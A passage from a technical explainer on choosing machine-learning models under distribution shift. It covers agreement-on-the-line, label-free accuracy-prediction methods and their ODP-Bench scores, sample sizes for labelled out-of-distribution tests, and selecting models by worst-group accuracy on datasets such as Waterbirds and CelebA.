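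Labels for the new source are often expensive, while unlabelled data are plentiful. Baek and colleagues use the unlabelled data to check whether ID accuracy is a good guide. Their method relies on agreement, the share of inputs on which two models predict the same class, and has four steps:

1. Measure the agreement of every pair of models on ID data and on unlabelled OOD data.
2. Plot each pair as a point on the probit scale and fit a line.
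3. If the points lie close to the line, assume that the models' accuracies also lie close to a line, and choose the model with the best ID accuracy.
4. To predict a model's OOD accuracy, put its ID accuracy into the equation of the agreement line.

Baek and colleagues call the pattern behind this "agreement-on-the-line". Across their datasets, the agreement trend was tight where the accuracy trend was tight, with nearly the same slope and intercept, and weak where the accuracy trend was weak:

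| OOD data | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.834 | 0.870 |
| FMoW-WILDS | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.954 |
| iWildCam | 0.738 | 0.424 | 0.700 | 0.411 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.373 | 0.381 |

For fog, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A model with 90% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.28, so its predicted OOD probit value is 0.870 × 1.28 − 0.239 = 0.88, which corresponds to 81% accuracy. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80%.

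A refined version also uses each model's OOD agreement with the others. Its average error was 0.3 to 3.9 points on the datasets with tight trends, 5.0 on iWildCam and 5.5 on Camelyon17. The models can be saved states from a single training run, so the method doesn't require training several models separately.

It makes sense that when models' OOD accuracies vary widely, their rates of agreement do too. A model with 95% OOD accuracy and one with 50% must disagree on at least 45% of the images, while two models with 95% can disagree on at most 10%. If the models have similar ID accuracy, as on Camelyon17, the pairs can have similar agreement rates on ID data and very different ones on OOD data. But nobody has proved the general pattern, and the slopes matched only for neural networks.

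A weak agreement trend is a sign that ID accuracy may be a poor guide, but not proof. On iWildCam, the accuracy trend has an R² of 0.738, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.86, so choosing a model by ID accuracy would still be reasonable.

### Agreement can't show the direction of the trend

Baek and colleagues left negative correlations between ID and OOD accuracy to future study. Agreement between models can't detect these correlations on its own. In a two-class task where OOD accuracy rises closely with ID accuracy, swapping the two labels on every OOD image would change each OOD accuracy *a* to 1 − *a*, so OOD accuracy would fall as ID accuracy rises. The models' predictions would stay the same, and so would their agreement.

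The same can happen without swapped labels. Return to the Waterbirds example in which shape is right 80% of the time and the background goes from 95% to 5%, and suppose that the two err independently. Model A uses only shape, B follows the background on a random 20% of the photos, and C does so on 40%:

| Measure | ID (%) | OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A | 80 | 80 |
| Accuracy of B | 83 | 65 |
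| Accuracy of C | 86 | 50 |
| Agreement of B and C | 89.9 | 66.1 |
| Agreement of A and C | 90.8 | 69.2 |
| Agreement of A and B | 95.4 | 84.6 |

Among these models, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, even though OOD agreement rises with ID agreement. A developer who chose by ID accuracy because the agreement trend is tight would pick C, the model with the lowest OOD accuracy.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes the accuracy trend as strong if and only if the agreement trend is strong, with matching slopes. Both examples show that this can't hold for every shift.

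Liang and colleagues found that agreement and accuracy curves nearly coincided on their datasets without spurious features. On the three datasets with such features, including Waterbirds, the agreement curve lay above the accuracy curve, so the method would overestimate OOD accuracy. Models that rely on the same background make the same mistakes, and two identical wrong answers count as agreement.

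### Other predictions without labels

Agreement is one of the ten methods that Yu and colleagues tested in *ODP-Bench*. Four did relatively well overall:

- ATC sets a confidence threshold on ID validation data and predicts that OOD accuracy will equal the share of new examples above it.
- Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model's prediction stays the same when the input changes slightly.
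- Agreement uses the line described above.
- COTT compares the predictions on new data with the class frequencies in the ID validation data.

The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy, so 1 means a method ranks the models perfectly and −1 means it ranks them in reverse order. For the last three datasets, the OOD test contains only one group on which models are expected to do badly: waterbirds on land, blond men, and ill women in CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays.

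| OOD test | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
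| CelebA | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| CheXpert | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

The general failure on natural shifts has exceptions, since all four methods did well on ImageNet-V2 and NICO++.

The failures are worst where subgroups carry a strong spurious correlation. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the reason. A network that has learned to associate blond hair with women may be very sure that a blond man isn't blond. As a check, they tested five methods on single classes of PACS, which are subgroups without a strong spurious correlation. The average rank correlations were 0.64 to 0.79, so testing on a subgroup is not enough to cause the failure.

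These three tests are unusually hard for COTT. It assumes that class frequencies hardly change, but each test contains only one class. The CelebA test also has only 180 photos, so chance affects the true ranking of the models.

A different method might work for a particular shift, but a developer would have to know which method to use. One method, which measures how well the classes separate in a network's features, had a rank correlation of 0.75 on Camelyon17 and 0.78 on CheXpert, but −0.85 on CivilComments.

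### How many labelled examples are enough?

A few labelled OOD examples can settle what unlabelled data can't. Suppose one model is 85% accurate at the new source and another 80%, and a developer tests both on the same random images. Write *b* for the share of images that only the better model gets right and *c* for the share that only the worse one gets right, so *b* − *c* is 0.05. The number of independent images needed is about

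*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / (*b* − *c*)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference between equally good models to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The answer depends on how much the models' errors overlap:

| Relation between the models' errors | *b* (%) | *c* (%) | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better model is right wherever the worse one is | 5 | 0 | 150 |
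| Partial overlap | 10 | 5 | 464 |
| Unrelated errors | 17 | 12 | 903 |

A developer who only has to choose which of the two models to ship needs fewer images. With partial overlap, the better model has about a 90% chance of scoring higher on 100 images.

Comparing many models on the same images makes the winner look more accurate than it is. If 20 models were all 80% accurate and made unrelated errors, the best score on 500 images would average about 83%. The developer should therefore measure the chosen model again on new images.

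Examples from one site are seldom independent. As with the tumour slides, the required number of images grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of images per site. Here ρ is the correlation, within a site, of the difference between the two models' results. Starting from 464 images, the number of sites needed is:

| Images per site | Sites needed, ρ = 0.01 | Sites needed, ρ = 0.1 |
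|---|---|---|
| 1 | 464 | 464 |
| 10 | 51 | 88 |
| 100 | 10 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 47 |

With ρ at 0.1, going from 100 to 1,000 images per site reduces the number of sites needed by four but requires labelling about nine times as many images in total. With fewer than about 46 sites, no number of images is enough. iWildCam's 48 test cameras would be just enough if each had the same number of photos. Camelyon17's 85,054 test patches all come from one hospital, so they can show which model is better there but not at new hospitals in general. A developer with a fixed labelling budget should spread it over as many sites as possible.

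### Choosing by the worst group

When developers know which feature is likely to be spurious, they can choose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on ID validation data. This requires group labels but no data from the new source. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* cites work by Idrissi and colleagues, who found that choosing by average ID accuracy instead can give much worse results.

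*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that every method in its comparison used group labels to choose the final model, including methods that train without them. Published scores for such methods can therefore be higher than those a developer without group labels would get.

The size of the smallest group also limits how reliable the choice of model is. With 50 validation images in that group and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that a model could fit a few minority images by coincidence and still rely heavily on the spurious feature. Trying fewer settings made such a model less likely to be chosen.

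Without group labels, one option is to choose a model by worst-class accuracy, as *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) does. This works only if the misleading images make up a substantial part of a class. Suppose a model recognises 99% of waterbirds on water and none on land. Its accuracy on the class is still 94% if 5% of the waterbirds in the validation set are on land, as in the Waterbirds training data. If half are on land, its accuracy drops to 49.5%, which is low enough to reveal the failure.

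Even average accuracy can be enough to choose a model if the validation set is balanced. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that its method reached 89.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without group labels, with models selected by mean validation accuracy, compared with 90.9% with group labels. The paper attributes this to validation data that resemble the test data, which most developers don't have.

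Another option is to infer the groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) does this and tunes its settings on a validation score for the inferred groups. However, the inferred groups may reflect the wrong feature. This happened in the reproducibility study on the Follicles dataset with SpRAy, which groups images by what drives a network's predictions. The model with the best validation score also did best on the test when the study used true group labels, but with SpRAy's labels, choosing by validation score was about as good as choosing at random. OODSelect needs no groups but does need labelled OOD images.

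Labelling some validation images by hand is often safer. With 100 images in each group, the standard error at 80% accuracy is 4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a model that fails on most of a group. Liang and colleagues recommend plotting the models' accuracy on one group against their accuracy on another, to see whether the candidates lie where both accuracies rise together or where one falls as the other rises.
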